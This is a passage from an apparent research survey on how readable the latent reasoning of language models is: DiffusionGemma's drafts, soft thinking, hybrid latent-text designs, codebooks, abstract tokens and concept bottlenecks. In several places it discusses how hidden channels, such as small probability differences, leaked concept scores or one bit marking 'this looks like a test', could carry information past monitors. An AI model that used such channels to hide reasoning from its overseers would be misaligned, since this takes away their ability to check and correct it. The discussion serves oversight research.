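Engels and colleagues then checked what the surviving tokens were by running DiffusionGemma on 800 prompts from WildChat, a dataset of user requests, and comparing each surviving token with the finished text. They counted a token as explained if it matched a final token within ten places of its own position, or if it was close in meaning to one of those tokens, defined as being among the 50 nearest neighbours in a table of embeddings. They counted all other surviving tokens as uninterpretable.

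Many of the top eight tokens were uninterpretable, especially at late steps, when the model is nearly certain of one token and the other seven are little more than noise. Engels and colleagues still treat these tokens as a concern because they can't rule out that the noise carries reasoning. With the 0.03 threshold, more than 85% of the tokens were explained even at the earliest steps. The threshold is therefore the better restriction, since it preserves performance and leaves mostly tokens that a reader can interpret.

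The matching rule is fairly strict for unusual tokens. With 21 positions and 50 neighbours for each, about 1,000 of the 262,000 tokens would count as a match, so a token picked at random would rarely pass. Common words such as "the" would pass much more often. A larger problem is that the restriction preserves the exact probabilities of the surviving tokens. A vector made of 0.71 "8" and 0.29 "12" looks the same to a reader as one made of 0.70 and 0.30, but a model could use the difference to carry other information. Nothing suggests that DiffusionGemma does this, but the experiment would not have detected it.

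Sheffield and colleagues classify DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model despite these results. The released model passes the full vectors, so the leading tokens are just a way to read them. The tokens become a bottleneck only if someone turns on the restriction. Since the restriction didn't lower benchmark scores, a developer could leave it on, which seems a better response to the objection than arguing over the label. The restricted model still wouldn't satisfy the NLS rule, which excludes averages of embeddings. Diffusion models such as LLaDA and Dream do satisfy it because they pass only tokens between steps.

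Sheffield and colleagues also predict that reading vectors in this way will work less well as models grow, which a test on one model can't settle. Engels and colleagues attribute much of their success to the self-conditioning formula, which pulls the vectors towards word embeddings, and warn that a different design or heavy reinforcement learning could make the vectors harder to read. Another open problem they list is whether the restriction fails on particular kinds of question, which an average over benchmarks would hide.

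### When every draft is readable but the reasoning is not

Readable drafts give variable transparency, but algorithmic transparency also requires working out how each draft led to the next. In an ordinary model the two nearly coincide, because the model produces words in the order they appear, and each word can depend only on those before it. Inside a canvas, all 256 positions can change at every step, and a word later in the text may have caused an earlier one.

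The clearest example is a number puzzle. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a sequence in which each term depends on earlier terms, but to replace the final digit of any number ending in 3 with "Gold". In the Fibonacci sequence, for instance, 13 would become "1Gold", but the model would still need 13 to calculate the next term, 8 + 13 = 21. DiffusionGemma sometimes solved the puzzle by writing "3" in the canvas, using it to compute the later terms, and overwriting it with "Gold" once those terms had settled. The "3" was a necessary step in the calculation, but a reader can see it only in the drafts.

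In another case, Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to answer before giving its reasoning. By the fourth step, its leading answer was 9. Over the next three steps it filled in the reasoning further along the canvas, then changed the answer to 8, which is correct (21² to 28²). The model settled on its final answer after writing the justification, even though the answer comes first in the finished text. A model that writes from left to right could not have revised its answer this way. DiffusionGemma sometimes keeps an early wrong answer instead of correcting it.

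An earlier step on the same question is harder to read. At step three, the canvas held a roughly equal mixture of two sentences, one with a two-digit answer and one with a single-digit answer. The extra digit shifted every later word by one place, so most positions had two candidate words. Each candidate was readable, but a reader would have to work out which ones belonged together. Engels and colleagues call this sequence smearing. They have only seen it involve spacing, and found no convincing case of the model holding two different lines of thought this way. If a future model did, it could be quite hard to reconstruct the two arguments from a list of likely words at each position.

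These cases were hand-picked, and nobody has measured how common they are. In a shorter account on the forum LessWrong, *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters*, the same researchers conclude that the model is still less algorithmically transparent than an ordinary one. The technical report cites their work for the opposite claim, that the readable vectors preserve the model's algorithmic transparency, but the evidence supports only the claim about variables.

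Engels and colleagues also compared how well a monitor could infer facts about each model's behaviour from its written reasoning and answer. The monitor did about equally well on DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4, even though DiffusionGemma's chains of thought were shorter, which would normally put it at a disadvantage. But the comparison covers only six of the twelve datasets, because on the others a model either didn't react enough to the test or, in one case, never misbehaved. The responses also ran over many canvases, and DiffusionGemma passes only text from one canvas to the next, as any ordinary model does between steps. The result therefore provides little evidence about reasoning that fits inside a single canvas. This limitation will matter more if later models use larger canvases, where a whole argument could take place before any text is final.

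### Averages of words in ordinary models

*Soft Thinking* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same formula in models that write from left to right. At each reasoning step, it feeds the same kind of weighted average back into the model instead of a chosen token. The model then returns to ordinary text for the answer. The method works on an existing reasoning model without extra training.

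The hope is that an average keeps several lines of reasoning alive. To find the true probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$, one would add up the contributions of every possible next token $t$, then of every token after that, and so on. Soft thinking replaces each of these sums with a single run on the average:

$$\sum_t p(t \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, t) \;\approx\; p\Big(y \;\Big|\; x,\ \sum_t p(t \mid x)\, e(t)\Big)$$

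where $e(t)$ is the embedding of token $t$. The two sides would be equal if the model's output depended on its input in a straight-line way. Real models are far from linear, so whether the approximation is any good has to be tested.

Zhang and colleagues reported modest gains on QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. Its average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 83.84% to 86.32%, and its reasoning was 11.6% shorter. The model was not trained on averaged inputs, so it can break down and repeat itself if it runs on them for too long. Zhang and colleagues therefore end the reasoning once the model has been confident for several steps in a row.

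Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used the same code in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* and found that soft thinking lowered scores. Over eight benchmarks, QwQ-32B averaged 80.06% with soft thinking and 82.35% with ordinary sampled text, and two other models lost about four and six points. Small tests explain some of the disagreement. The two groups' soft-thinking scores for QwQ-32B on the 2024 AIME were 83.33% and 76.67%, a difference of two correct answers out of 30.

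Wu and colleagues also looked for the parallel reasoning directly. Over nearly a million steps, they compared the model's predictions from the full average with its predictions from the top token alone and from the runner-up alone. The average gave almost the same predictions as the top token. They then built mixtures with 60% of one token and 40% of another and applied vocabulary projection at each layer. Both continuations were visible in the first two or three layers, then the weaker one faded. Soft thinking thus behaves much like always choosing the most likely word, which tends to produce dull and repetitive text. When Wu and colleagues added random noise to the mixing weights, soft thinking became more accurate than ordinary sampling.

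If the model mostly ignores everything but the top token, printing that token shows a reader nearly all of what the next step uses, though the method then gains little from passing a mixture. The finding applies to models not trained on mixtures. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to soft thinking, which could teach a model to use the rest of the mixture. Such training also removes one of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' reasons for counting mixtures as readable.

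### Taking turns between vectors and text

Hybrid designs let a model alternate between reasoning in vectors and writing text. They differ mainly in what triggers the switch. *SwiReasoning* (2025) applies a fixed rule to a model without further training. The model starts writing when its next-token probabilities become more concentrated than at the last switch, and returns to vectors when they become more spread out, provided it has written for a minimum number of steps. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) reports that this rule improves accuracy by 1.8 to 3.1 points and token efficiency by 57% to 79%, and proposes training a model to emit a switching token instead. *TARPO* (2026) trains a model to choose between a word and a vector at every step. *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (2026) adds a small gate to make the same choice. Its training examples are written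 solutions in which only the most important tokens stay as text.

The model can usually pass information around these written steps without putting it into words. When a model reasons in vectors, its software stores keys and values for each latent position, just as it does for words, and later steps can attend to those entries directly. Suppose a hybrid model works out 3 × 4 in vectors, writes "12", and goes back to vectors for the subtraction. The subtraction can use the written "12", but it can also attend to the latent positions where the multiplication took place.

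This differs from the cache of an ordinary model, where a stored result can feed only higher layers, so a chain of such results must end at the top layer. A continuous thought enters at the bottom layer, and even that layer's stored entries for it contain the results of all the earlier passes. A later latent span can read those entries and continue the reasoning through the full stack of layers.

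The 60-layer example model has a depth of 4,920 per pass. Suppose it alternates ten latent spans of 20 thoughts each with written steps. If the model can still read earlier spans during later ones, the longest unread chain is about 200 passes, or a depth of 984,000. If the software cleared the latent positions after each written step, the longest chain would be about 20 passes, or a depth of 98,400. The interval between written steps sets the depth only in the second case. The software would also have to recompute the stored entries for the written words, because these picked up information from the latent positions while the model was writing. DiffusionGemma does the equivalent when it reprocesses each finished canvas as plain text.

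The hybrids described in most detail deliberately keep the latent entries. *LaTER* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the model explore a problem in vectors and then write out a solution. Li, Wang and colleagues stress that the written solution should build on the latent exploration, so the switch to text is not a reset. Without training, this method raised Qwen3-14B's score on the 2025 AIME from 70.0% to 73.3% and cut the average length from 15,730 to 10,661 steps, including latent steps. A trained version scored 80.0%. The exam has 30 problems, so those gains amount to one and three extra correct answers. Results elsewhere were mixed. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the untrained method raised Qwen3-14B from 93.4% to 97.2% but lowered OLMo3-32B-Think from 97.6% to 93.6%. The method reduces length more dependably than it improves accuracy.

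Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, extend the idea to agents that use tools such as web search. Their HybridAgent thinks in vectors, writes text to call a tool, reads the result and continues, keeping all its stored latent entries throughout the task. They say it must keep them because a mixed record of words and vectors can't be rebuilt from text, which is what a word bottleneck would require. They report an average improvement of 10.4% over other agents on eleven benchmarks, with 35.5% to 54.7% fewer tokens.

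The same two systems show how much a latent span's readability depends on training. Li and colleagues applied vocabulary projection to LaTER's vectors, and the early ones often came out as empty strings or line breaks. Zou and colleagues matched each of HybridAgent's vectors to its nearest word and got rough but readable text that fitted the surrounding reasoning. Their training explains much of this result, which they call surprising. They started from written solutions, marked some stretches as latent, and trained a small adapter to produce vectors close to the embeddings of the words they replaced. LaTER's untrained version has no such target. HybridAgent's readable text is still a side reader, because the next step receives the vector and not the nearest word.

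In the hybrid method SwiReasoning, the model reasons in text when it is confident and in vectors when it is unsure. LaTER similarly puts exploration in vectors and checking in text. This may be efficient, but the steps where a model weighs its options are then the most likely to go unwritten, and an overseer would often learn most from those. SwiReasoning limits how many times a model can switch, but limiting the length of each latent span and clearing the cache would be more useful for oversight.

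### Forcing whole sentences through text

A direct way to measure the effect of a word bottleneck is to run the same system with and without one. Hwang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) built a system that allows this comparison in *Let's Predict Sentence by Sentence*. It reasons one sentence-sized step at a time. An encoder turns a sentence into a single vector, a reasoning model predicts the vector for the next sentence, and a decoder can turn that vector back into words.

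In the text mode, the system decodes every predicted vector into a sentence, encodes the sentence again and gives the reasoning model the new vector:

$$h_{t+1} = E\big(D(\hat{h}_{t+1})\big)$$

where $\hat{h}_{t+1}$ is the predicted vector, $D$ is the decoder and $E$ is the encoder. Anything the sentence doesn't express is lost, so this is a true bottleneck. In the vector mode, the system feeds $\hat{h}_{t+1}$ back unchanged, as Coconut does, and the decoder is at most a side reader.

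Hwang and colleagues tried several kinds of sentence vector. One kind stores a sentence so that the decoder can reproduce it, and the decoder reproduced sentences exactly at least 98.5% of the time. Another stores whatever helps predict the next sentence. All the systems used GPT-2. The table gives accuracy in per cent, text mode first and vector mode second. Blocksworld is a planning task about stacking blocks, and CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge.

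| Kind of sentence vector | ProsQA | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the sentence | 83.6 / 86.0 | 28.5 / 27.5 | 38.9 / 29.6 | 32.9 / 30.8 |
| Predicts the next sentence | 91.4 / 92.6 | 35.2 / 37.0 | 39.0 / 37.4 | 70.0 / 70.5 |
| Predicts, but kept close to the reproducing kind | 79.8 / 81.6 | 40.3 / 35.5 | 37.1 / 38.3 | 76.3 / 80.8 |
| Reproducing kind in, predicting kind out | 83.8 / 85.4 | 34.9 / 33.6 | 40.3 / 29.3 | 67.1 / 52.4 |
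| Ordinary written steps, for comparison | 77.5 | 35.7 | 43.4 | 84.3 |

Text scored higher than vectors in half of the sixteen comparisons. Its largest loss was 4.5 points, on Blocksworld, and its largest gain was 14.7 points, on the same task with a different kind of vector. Text probably helped in these cases because small errors in a predicted vector build up if the system keeps feeding it back, while decoding and re-encoding replaces it with a clean vector for a real sentence. On ProsQA, the logic puzzles where Coconut also did well, vectors scored higher every time, but by less than 2.5 points.

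The bottleneck affects computation more than accuracy. On Blocksworld, the vector mode used 28.57 billion operations, about half the 58.69 billion used by ordinary written steps, while the text mode used 52.26 billion. On tasks with shorter solutions, the text mode's extra decoding and encoding can cancel out the saving. A developer who adopted sentence vectors to save money would therefore have a reason to switch the text mode off.

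The training method makes the sentences more trustworthy than the output of many latent systems. Hwang and colleagues trained the reasoning model on vectors that the encoder had made from real solution steps, and judged each prediction by whether the decoder could turn it into the correct next sentence. No training signal ran back from a later step through an earlier prediction, so the model could not learn to hide useful information in its vectors for later steps. Further training in vector mode on final answers alone would remove that protection.

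The text mode has a small depth, with roughly one pass each through the encoder, the reasoning model and the decoder before the next readable word. Sheffield and colleagues worry about models that produce 10,000 tokens in one go, but consider a sentence at a time acceptable. However, Hwang and colleagues used GPT-2, which is a very small model, and an idealised signal to tell the system when to stop reasoning. Their experiment measures how much the bottleneck reduces performance, but ordinary written steps still beat every version on GSM8K and Blocksworld, so it doesn't yet give a strong reason to use sentence vectors.

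## Can each thought be limited to a fixed set of symbols or named concepts?

Forcing a model's reasoning through sentences takes a lot of compute, because the model has to run a full pass for every token. Designers can use less compute by keeping the model's internal vectors but allowing them only a fixed number of values. After each step, the software replaces the hidden state with the closest match from a finite list, and later steps receive only the match. Designers can also split the state into separate numbers and train each one to stand for a named concept, such as "sports".

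### Turning a vector into a symbol

Engineers call the replacement method vector quantisation and the list a codebook. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers and the codebook has four entries: A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (−1, 0) and D = (0, −1). If a step produces the state (0.9, 0.2), the software computes its squared distance to each entry, which is 0.05 for A, 1.45 for B, 3.65 for C and 2.25 for D. A is the nearest, so the next step receives (1, 0). The state (0.8, −0.1) would also be replaced by A, so later steps could not use the difference between the two states.

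Naming one of four entries takes two bits. In general, a symbol from a list of $N$ carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits, however long the codebook's vectors are. It carries less if the model uses some entries more often than others.

Training has to find useful entries and also teach the network to produce states that lie close to them. For a state $h$ and its nearest entry $c$, the usual loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\text{sg}[h] - c\|^2 + \beta\,\|h - \text{sg}[c]\|^2$$

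where $\text{sg}$ ("stop gradient") means that training treats the quantity in brackets as a constant. The first term moves the entry towards the state. The second moves the state towards the entry, and $\beta$ sets how strongly. One difficulty remains: a small nudge to (0.9, 0.2) still gives A, so later steps provide no slope for training to follow. The standard workaround, the straight-through estimator, calculates the correction for the entry and applies it to the original state, as if the replacement had never happened.

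Limiting each thought to a fixed set of symbols loses detail, but it lets people measure how often each symbol occurs and whether it is associated with a known fact about the input. Liu (2026) points out in *Probing the Latent World* that this is possible because the sequence of symbols is a complete record of what passed through the bottleneck. Liu tried this on V-JEPA 2, a model that learns from video, using a codebook of eight symbols. The symbol frequencies differed between pairs of actions chosen to contrast in grip, object shape or timing, and chance could not plausibly explain the differences.

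However, the differences were small. A symbol gave between 0.036 and 0.117 bits of information about which action the video showed, out of a maximum of one bit for two possible actions. Liu's codebook was also added alongside a finished model to read it, so its symbols recorded what survived quantisation, not what V-JEPA 2 itself passed on. As Liu says, a symbol such as number 5 has no intrinsic meaning, so someone has to find out what it corresponds to.

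### A codebook made from pictures of written reasoning

In *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to give the symbols a meaning from the start by deriving them from written solutions. Their method, Discrete Latent Reasoning (DLR), first turns each solution into an image of its text. A visual encoder built for reading documents compresses the image into a short sequence of vectors, and vector quantisation replaces each vector with one of 10,000 codebook entries. A decoder then learns to recover the original text from these entries. They trained this system on about a million solutions to maths problems.

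Text is rendered as images to compress it. An image containing up to 2,048 text tokens becomes at most 256 vectors, and a short solution to a word problem becomes only a handful. Each entry in the fixed set is a list of 896 numbers, but specifying which entry is used takes only about 13.3 bits.

The language model then learns to use the entries as extra tokens in its vocabulary, in three stages:

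1. Chang and colleagues freeze the language model and train only two small adapters, which translate between the codebook's vectors and the model's own. The training text is a series of codes followed by the written solution they came from.
2. They train the whole model to read a question, write the codes for its solution, and then write the answer.
3. They apply reinforcement learning. The model writes its own codes and earns a reward for a correct answer, with a small bonus for correct formatting. It also earns a reward if a second model reaches the correct answer after reading the question and the decoder's translation of the codes.

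The last reward is meant to keep the codes translatable while the model optimises them. It is a loose check, because the second model also has the question and may solve an easy problem despite a poor translation. Without this reward, one version's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 63.3% to 59.6%.

With Qwen3-4B as the base, DLR scored 62.2% on GSM8K using 6.5 codes on average. The same model scored 83.1% with written steps, which took about 120 tokens, and 27.4% with no reasoning. DLR therefore recovered a little over 60% of the benefit of written reasoning at about a twentieth of its length. On a version of the test with larger numbers, DLR scored 19.3%, compared with 52.3% with written steps and 9.2% with no reasoning, so it recovered less than a quarter of the benefit.

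Chang and colleagues also tested three sizes of a related model on MATH-500. DLR used just under 30 codes per problem, while written solutions took about 300 tokens. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model size | No reasoning | DLR before reinforcement learning | DLR after it | Written steps, no reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 20.8 | 29.4 | 34.0 | 29.2 |
| 4 billion | 29.4 | 35.4 | 44.6 | 55.8 |
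| 8 billion | 33.5 | 39.8 | 54.0 | 69.4 |

They conclude from these results that the codes do not act as an information bottleneck, but the table suggests otherwise. The fair comparison is between the two versions without reinforcement learning. In that comparison, written steps score about the same as DLR in the smallest model and almost 30 points higher in the largest. Larger models seem to gain much more from written steps than they can from 30 codes. But the limited set of codes may not be the only cause of the gap, since the models already knew how to use words and had just 7,500 examples from which to learn to reason in codes.

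Adding symbols to the codebook doesn't close the gap. Accuracy rose as the codebook grew from 2,500 entries to 10,000, then levelled off or fell slightly as it grew to 40,000. Using fewer codes per problem lowered accuracy more. When Chang and colleagues halved the font size in the images, the average number of codes fell from 5.2 to 2.8, and average accuracy on four sets of word problems fell from 57.3% to 51.7%.

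The evidence that discrete codes beat continuous thoughts is weaker than it looks. Chang and colleagues list the continuous method CODI at 13.3% on GSM8K with the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, and the discrete method DLR at 43.4%. They took the CODI figure from an earlier comparison. Shen and colleagues' own figure for CODI with that model was 55.6%, which would put the continuous method ahead.

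### Reasoning in tokens that start with no meaning

DLR's codes come from text. *Token Assorted* (2025), an earlier design, also kept a link to text by replacing each run of 16 written reasoning tokens with one learned symbol and leaving later tokens in words. *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) removes this link. Its method, Abstract Chain-of-Thought, adds 64 new tokens with random embeddings to the vocabulary, and the model writes up to 128 of them before its answer. Each token carries at most 6 bits, so a whole chain carries at most about 768 bits.

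Random tokens are useless at first, so training begins with written solutions. The model receives the question, the written solution, a string of the new tokens and the answer. Attention is restricted so that the new tokens can draw on the written solution, but the answer can draw only on the question and the new tokens. Anything useful in the solution therefore has to reach the answer through the new tokens. In the next phase, the model is trained without written solutions, using token strings it generates from the question alone. After three rounds of both phases, Ramji and colleagues apply reinforcement learning, with another language model scoring the answers.

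During the first phase, much more than 6 bits per token can reach the answer, because the model produces the answer using the hidden states at the new tokens' positions, and these states contain information from the written solution. In normal use the written solution is absent, so the software could rebuild every stored state from the question and the symbols. The symbols are then a true bottleneck, as words are in an ordinary model.

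Abstract Chain-of-Thought performs nearly as well as written reasoning. Using this method, Qwen3-8B scored 90.8% on MATH-500 with an average of 144 tokens, including the answer. A model that Ramji and colleagues trained to reason in words, also with reinforcement learning, scored 92.6% with 1,671 tokens. On HotpotQA, which asks questions that require combining several facts, the abstract version scored slightly higher (58.8 against 58.1).

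These figures overstate how much reasoning happens in the new tokens. A model trained to answer without a reasoning section already scored 85.8% on MATH-500, so the new tokens and the reinforcement learning together added five points. On the 2025 AIME, the abstract version used 3,438 tokens per problem. At most 128 of those can be abstract, so the model must have written more than 3,300 tokens of ordinary text in its answers, and it probably did much of its reasoning there.

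The choice and order of the symbols seem to affect the model's answers. Shuffling the symbols lowered its MATH-500 score from 90.6% to 82.8%, though part of that drop may come from giving the model strings unlike any it trained on. Cutting the symbols off after 32 lowered the score to 84.6%, and a model trained to pause on identical filler tokens instead scored only 78.6%.

All 64 tokens were equally common at the start of the warm-up, but by the end of reinforcement learning the model used a few very often and most of them rarely, much as people use words. Ramji and colleagues take this resemblance to language as evidence that the model learned meaningful concepts and reuses them. The evidence is weak, because many meaningless processes produce the same uneven pattern. Nobody has yet said what the most common token, labelled F, stands for.

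### Does a small alphabet make a thought readable?

Whether a chain of abstract tokens should count as readable depends on what one wants from a checkpoint.

Sheffield and colleagues describe an alternative to their own position, in which any point where the model outputs only a few bits at a time would count as a bottleneck, whatever the bits mean. Applying this rule requires no judgement about how developers trained the model. Abstract Chain-of-Thought would pass and Coconut would fail. Sheffield and colleagues think this might be tolerable in practice, because they expect wide channels like Coconut's to give a real advantage over written reasoning well before meaningless tokens do. If so, developers looking for better performance would turn first to wide channels, which fail the rule.

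They also describe two ways the rule could fail. A tight limit rewards a model for packing as much as possible into each symbol, which could encourage hidden codes. A system could also obey the limit without being constrained by it. Suppose one pass computes thousands of bits and stores them in a cache, and the next several thousand passes only release them one symbol at a time. Each pass obeys the limit, but the system as a whole works as if there were no limit. A rule against this would have to allow ordinary caching, which nearly every model uses.

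The other view is that the meaning has to come from human language, as Sheffield and colleagues require for NLS depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer a test that separates the two views. The tester first retrains the model a little on paraphrases, so that unfamiliar wording alone doesn't lower its performance. The tester then replaces the content of the checkpoint with a paraphrase that means the same thing to a person, and sees whether the model does as well as before. If performance drops, the model was using something in the original that people would not regard as part of its meaning. Nobody can run this test on Abstract Chain-of-Thought, because a symbol without a human meaning has no paraphrase. One could run it on DLR by translating its codes into text, rewording the text, turning the new wording into an image and encoding the image again.

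DLR is harder to classify. It adds codes to the vocabulary, which breaks Sheffield and colleagues' rule against expanding what a model can output. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow that a state trained only to imitate something that came from human text keeps some connection to human language. DLR's codes begin that way, but the reinforcement learning then trains the model to choose them for purposes other than imitation.

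The second view is more useful for oversight. A narrow channel limits how much a model can pass on unseen, which helps, but the most worrying messages are short. A model needs only one bit to record "this looks like a test". The main advantage of a narrow channel is that it makes the missing meanings easier to look for. With 64 symbols, researchers could compile a dictionary, provided each symbol means roughly the same thing wherever it appears. If meanings depend on the surrounding symbols, the dictionary would have to cover combinations, and there are about a billion billion possible strings of ten symbols.

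### Giving every unit a name

Concept bottleneck models use concepts whose meanings are fixed in advance, so no one has to search for them later. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020 for classifiers, according to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). The first part of the network converts the input into scores for a list of concepts that people chose and labelled. The second part predicts the answer from those scores alone, using a weighted sum in the original design. Training uses two losses, one for errors in the concept scores and one for errors in the answer.

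Limiting a system to a fixed set of concepts can make its decisions less accurate. *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) tests a system that judges pain in sheep from their faces. Its three-way decision must pass through a bottleneck of eight numbers that describe regions of the face. The system's agreement with the correct labels was 0.524, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same kind of network scored 0.609 with no bottleneck and no explanation.

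The sheep model's concepts were 80.1% accurate, below the 86.9% that always guessing the most common state for each region would have scored. The model gave up accuracy on common states to catch the rare ones that indicate pain. That trade-off is sensible, but the overall figure hides it. Averaging could also hide a serious fault, since a concept that applies to one case in a hundred can be wrong every time it applies and still score 99%.

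A more basic problem is leakage. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) trace it to the concept loss, which requires each score to encode its concept but doesn't stop it from encoding anything else, so in the worst case a single score could encode the entire input.

To see why training encourages this, suppose a language model has to predict the next word of a news story using only its score for one concept, "sports". The story is about a footballer, and the next word is "he" or "she" with equal probability. If the score carries only the topic, the model can do no better than 50%, a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Now let the score be 0.91 when the footballer is a woman and 0.90 when the footballer is a man. Both round to "yes, sports", but if the final layer multiplies the score by 1,000 and subtracts 905, it gets +5 for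 a woman and −5 for a man, which makes the right pronoun more than 99% likely. The word loss falls by nearly 0.69, while the average concept loss rises by only 0.006, from 0.094 if both scores were 0.91 to 0.100.

A person reading "sports: 0.91" would learn the topic but not that the score also encodes the pronoun. Editing the score would be misleading too, because changing 0.91 to 0.90 changes the pronoun without changing the stated topic. Leakage helps the model whenever the listed concepts don't fully determine the answer, which Almudévar and colleagues note is usually the case in real tasks.

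One remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before passing it on. Both footballers' scores then become 1, so the pronoun can no longer be recovered from them. A rounded concept bottleneck is a kind of codebook. Eight yes-or-no concepts allow 256 combinations, or 8 bits, and each combination has a description in words. But rounding also discards legitimate detail. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says strict bottlenecks tend to be less accurate because they lose useful information. Rounding also doesn't prevent a model from falsely reporting a concept to signal something else.

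Almudévar and colleagues prefer to add a third loss, which penalises a score for containing anything that its concept can't predict. For a yes-or-no concept, training pulls the score towards 3 for yes and −3 for no, and the model adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. This noise hides a gap of 0.01 between two kinds of footballer. A gap large enough to show through the noise would move the score well away from 3, which the third loss would penalise.

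Other designs express the concepts in words. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) has one model describe an image in several captions and a separate classifier work from the captions. The captioning model is frozen, so it can't learn to hide helpful signals in its phrasing. In *Chat-CBM* (2025), a language model makes the prediction from a list of concepts written in words, which removes the decimals that could carry hidden information. Its developers acknowledge that the system does worse when the list of concepts is incomplete, which is when an ordinary concept bottleneck would have leaked information.

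### Named concepts in a language model

A model that has to write about anything needs more than eight concepts. The largest attempt so far is Steerling-8B, which Madsen and colleagues built at the company Guide Labs. They first had software tag millions of documents and merged the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, from broad topics such as tourism to matters of style such as sarcasm. They then used these concepts to label over a trillion tokens of training text. In a pilot study, people rated how well each concept's name fitted the words associated with it. The software's names scored 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people scored 3.50.

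Steerling's concept module sits between the last layer and the step that scores possible tokens. It splits the hidden state $h$ into three parts:

$$\bar{h} = \underbrace{\sum_i k_i K_i}_{\text{known concepts}} + \underbrace{\sum_j u_j U_j}_{\text{unknown concepts}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon}_{\text{remainder}}$$

Each $K_i$ is a vector for a named concept, and $k_i$ is a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly that concept is present. The unknown concepts work the same way but have no names, and there are many more of them. Because the next step is linear, one can calculate exactly how much each concept raised or lowered the score of any token. A user can also change the text by turning a concept up or down.

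The loss in performance seems modest. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size, which had 2 to 16 times as much training compute, so the gap may partly reflect less training rather than the use of concepts. In smaller experiments with and without the concept module, Madsen and colleagues found a small penalty that stayed constant over a thousandfold range of compute. The larger models also relied more on the concepts and less on the remainder.

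Steerling keeps its accuracy partly by not being a strict bottleneck. Madsen and colleagues define the remainder as what is left after subtracting the two sets of concepts from the hidden state $h$. When the model keeps the whole remainder, the three parts add up to $h$, so no information is lost. During training they randomly drop parts of the remainder to discourage the model from relying on it, but they don't do the same for the unknown concepts. Because the scores are decimals, a named concept can also carry information that its name doesn't cover. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The calculation of the concept's effect would be correct even though its name was incomplete.

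The module has further limits for multi-step reasoning. It works after all the layers have finished, showing which concepts favoured the next word, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim to make the computation inside those layers understandable. Its concepts are also mostly topics and styles. In the pen problem, the list might show "arithmetic" and "shopping" while the unknown concepts or the remainder carried the 12. A concept bottleneck for reasoning would need places for values, such as "total cost so far", and designers would have to anticipate which values each kind of problem requires.

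## Can a model be trained so that its hidden states translate into text?

A translator is a language model that takes in a hidden state and describes it in ordinary words. It needs no list of concepts, so it could report "total cost so far: £12" even if nobody had planned for that value. But a language model can write fluent text about any vector, so the accuracy of its description depends heavily on what training compares the text with. Some methods compare it with a worked solution, some with the hidden state itself, and some with known answers to questions.

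### Making each thought spell out its step

Coconut's training replaces written steps with continuous thoughts. *SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the written steps as training targets. It adds a second language model, called an auxiliary decoder, which receives only one latent step and has to write the step it replaced. In the pen problem, the decoder would have to write "3 × 4 = 12" from the first latent step and "20 − 12 = 8" from the second.

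The loss adds this task to the usual one of answering correctly:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda_{\text{step}}\sum_{k}\sum_{t}\log p_\phi\big(y_{k,t}\mid z_k,\, y_{k,<t}\big)\;-\;\lambda_{\text{lm}}\sum_t \log p_\theta\big(a_t\mid x,\, z_{1:K},\, a_{<t}\big)$$

Here $z_k$ is the $k$-th latent step, $y_{k,t}$ is token $t$ of the written step it replaced, and $a_t$ is token $t$ of the answer to the question $x$. The decoder's parameters are $\phi$, the reasoning model's are $\theta$, and the two $\lambda$ values set the balance between the tasks. Training uses the decoder's errors to adjust both the decoder and, through $z_k$, the reasoning model, so the latent steps become easier to translate as the decoder learns to translate them.

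Wei and colleagues added the decoder in large part to improve accuracy. When they gave Coconut five latent steps instead of four, training sometimes collapsed, and accuracy on GSM8k fell to 12.5%. The latent steps in the collapsed model had become nearly identical, with an average distance of 4.21 between them instead of 28.34. Projecting them onto the vocabulary produced many numbers but almost no operators such as + and −. Adding the decoder prevented the collapse and raised the distance to 32.81.

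The table gives accuracy on GSM8k in per cent.

| Base model and method | Without the decoder | With the decoder | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | 36.6 | 44.8 | 42.7 |
| GPT-2, CODI | 42.0 | 42.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Coconut | 33.2 | 42.2 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, CODI | 52.7 | 56.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, CODI | 60.8 | 62.3 | 71.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CODI | 61.1 | 64.1 | 71.7 |

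The decoder helped in every case, but only Coconut on GPT-2 overtook reasoning in written steps. On the largest model, the gap with written steps shrank from 10.6 points to 7.6.

After training, Wei and colleagues discard the decoder. The model's answers stay the same, and it runs as fast as an ordinary latent reasoning model. People can reattach the decoder when they want to read the latent steps. In one example, about a field of 120 watermelons, the steps decode to 0.3 × 120 = 36, 120 − 36 = 84, ¾ × 84 = 63 and 84 − 63 = 21, which is the right answer. The evidence for readability consists of examples like this one rather than a measurement of how often the decoded steps are correct.

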